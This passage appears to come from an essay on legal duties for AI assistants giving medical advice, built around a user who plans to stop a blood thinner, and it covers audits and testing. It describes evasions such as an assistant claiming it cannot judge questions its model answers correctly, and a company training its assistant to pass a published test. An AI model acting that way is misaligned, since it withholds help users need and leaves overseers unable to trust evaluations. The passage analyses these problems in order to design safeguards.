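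| What evasion would it invite? | Limiting the job to "general information" | Reciting every risk in the drug's leaflet | Choosing "I can't judge this" for every hard question |

An assistant could satisfy all three duties in a few sentences. It could advise him not to stop taking the drug tonight, because it protects him from a stroke and the risk can return soon after he stops. It could add that bruising is a common side effect, that his doctor may be able to change the treatment, and that a pharmacist could talk to him by phone today. It should also tell him to get emergency help for heavy bleeding. It could then answer his question about the pills.

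The assistant doesn't know why he takes the drug unless he has told it. Under the doctor-like duty, it should ask, but give the general warning without waiting for his reply. An auditor-like conclusion would state firmly that stopping without advice is dangerous and add that the assistant can't say whether he should still be taking the drug in a year.

He may reply that he feels fine and doesn't want a lecture. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a system should tell people what to do about its limits, and should keep doing so when they question an answer or ask for confirmation. By that standard, the assistant shouldn't drop the warning just because he objects. It needn't repeat the warning in full, and the decision is still his.

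Each evasion in the table has a partial remedy. Courts could ignore a limit on the scope of the advice once the user has revealed a specific danger, as English law does for surveyors who see signs of a hidden defect. A rule like the one for doctors could require the assistant to state the most important risk first. Under a rule like the one for auditors, a tester could count how often the assistant says it can't judge a case that its model answers correctly in other tests.

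To recover damages for a stroke, the man would still have to show that a warning would have changed his mind. The company would have a good argument that it wouldn't have, because he had already decided to stop and had refused to see his doctor. A regulator that enforced the duty directly could act on the transcript without proving that a warning would have changed his decision.

### Would the duties work on a company?

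A state can take away a doctor's license, and a doctor may also feel ashamed of having misled a patient. A model can't be licensed or shamed, but a government can register the company instead, as the robo-adviser rules show. Suspension would be harder to use against an AI company than against a doctor, whose patients can usually find another. If a regulator suspended a popular assistant's health answers, millions of people would lose them at once, including those with no doctor. Fines and orders to fix a particular fault are therefore more credible threats.

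The company also often doesn't know whom it is advising. The man could be a patient, a worried son describing his father's plan, or a novelist. This makes it hard to apply the part of the *Montgomery* test that depends on what matters to a particular patient. Not knowing who is asking is a weaker excuse for leaving out the stroke warning, which would be useful to a patient or a son and harmless to a novelist. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations would know more, but users would have to give up some privacy.

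An AI company's policy governs millions of answers, so a mistake in training can affect everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a doctor who plays down the risk of stroke endangers only her own patients. A badly written legal duty would affect just as many answers. If a court held a company liable because its assistant didn't mention a rare side effect, the company might make the assistant list rare side effects in every answer about every drug.

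In the United States, the First Amendment also limits what the state can make a company say. When the Supreme Court struck down the notices California required of pregnancy centers in *NIFLA*, it distinguished them from informed-consent laws, which require doctors to disclose certain information before a medical procedure. A chatbot conversation usually isn't tied to any procedure, so a law dictating its warnings would be harder to defend.

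Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Bloomberg Government that without protection, the government could impose its own views through chatbots. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, replied that even speech isn't always protected. A general duty to take care would probably be safer from a free-speech challenge than required wording, because the company could choose how to give the warning. An auditor-like duty would be the most open to challenge because it requires fixed phrases.

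AI companies are easier to check than professionals in other ways, because transcripts already exist and a tester can send the same message to the same version of an assistant many times. Evans and colleagues expected that partly automated checks could make high standards much cheaper to enforce on AI systems than on people.

Suppose 200,000 people a year tell an assistant that they are about to stop an important drug, and it leaves out the main danger in 2% of its replies, so 4,000 people get no warning. A tester who sent 1,000 realistic messages would expect to find about 20 failures and could estimate the true rate as roughly 1% to 3%, without waiting for someone to have a stroke or reading private conversations. The numbers are invented, but the method would work for any danger that experts can agree on in advance.

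A company could train its assistant to pass such a test if all the questions were published, so the tester should keep some secret and replace them regularly. Like a fair test for flattery, the test should also penalize the opposite mistake, which here is giving needless warnings about minor risks.

### The audits that companies have agreed to

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

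As announced, these audits probably won't assess the quality of ordinary advice. An auditor of internal controls might check whether a company has a safety team and follows its own procedures, and could approve both without testing the assistant's answers to, for example, questions about a blood thinner. The standards could still require companies to test for missing warnings, but nothing announced so far includes that requirement.

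Audits under the proposed FRONTIER Act would have a similar gap. According to Steptoe's summary of the version introduced in the House, large developers would need a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. Bad advice about one man's medication is far too small a danger to count as catastrophic, even if thousands of people get the same advice.

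An audit of advice would also have the main weakness of financial auditing, a conflict of interest, if the company chose and paid the auditor. Some of the protections used there could help, such as limits on the other services an auditor can sell the company and a public inspector who rechecks a sample of the auditor's work. The auditor would need access to the version of the AI that people use, including its system prompt, and the freedom to publish bad results without the company's approval.
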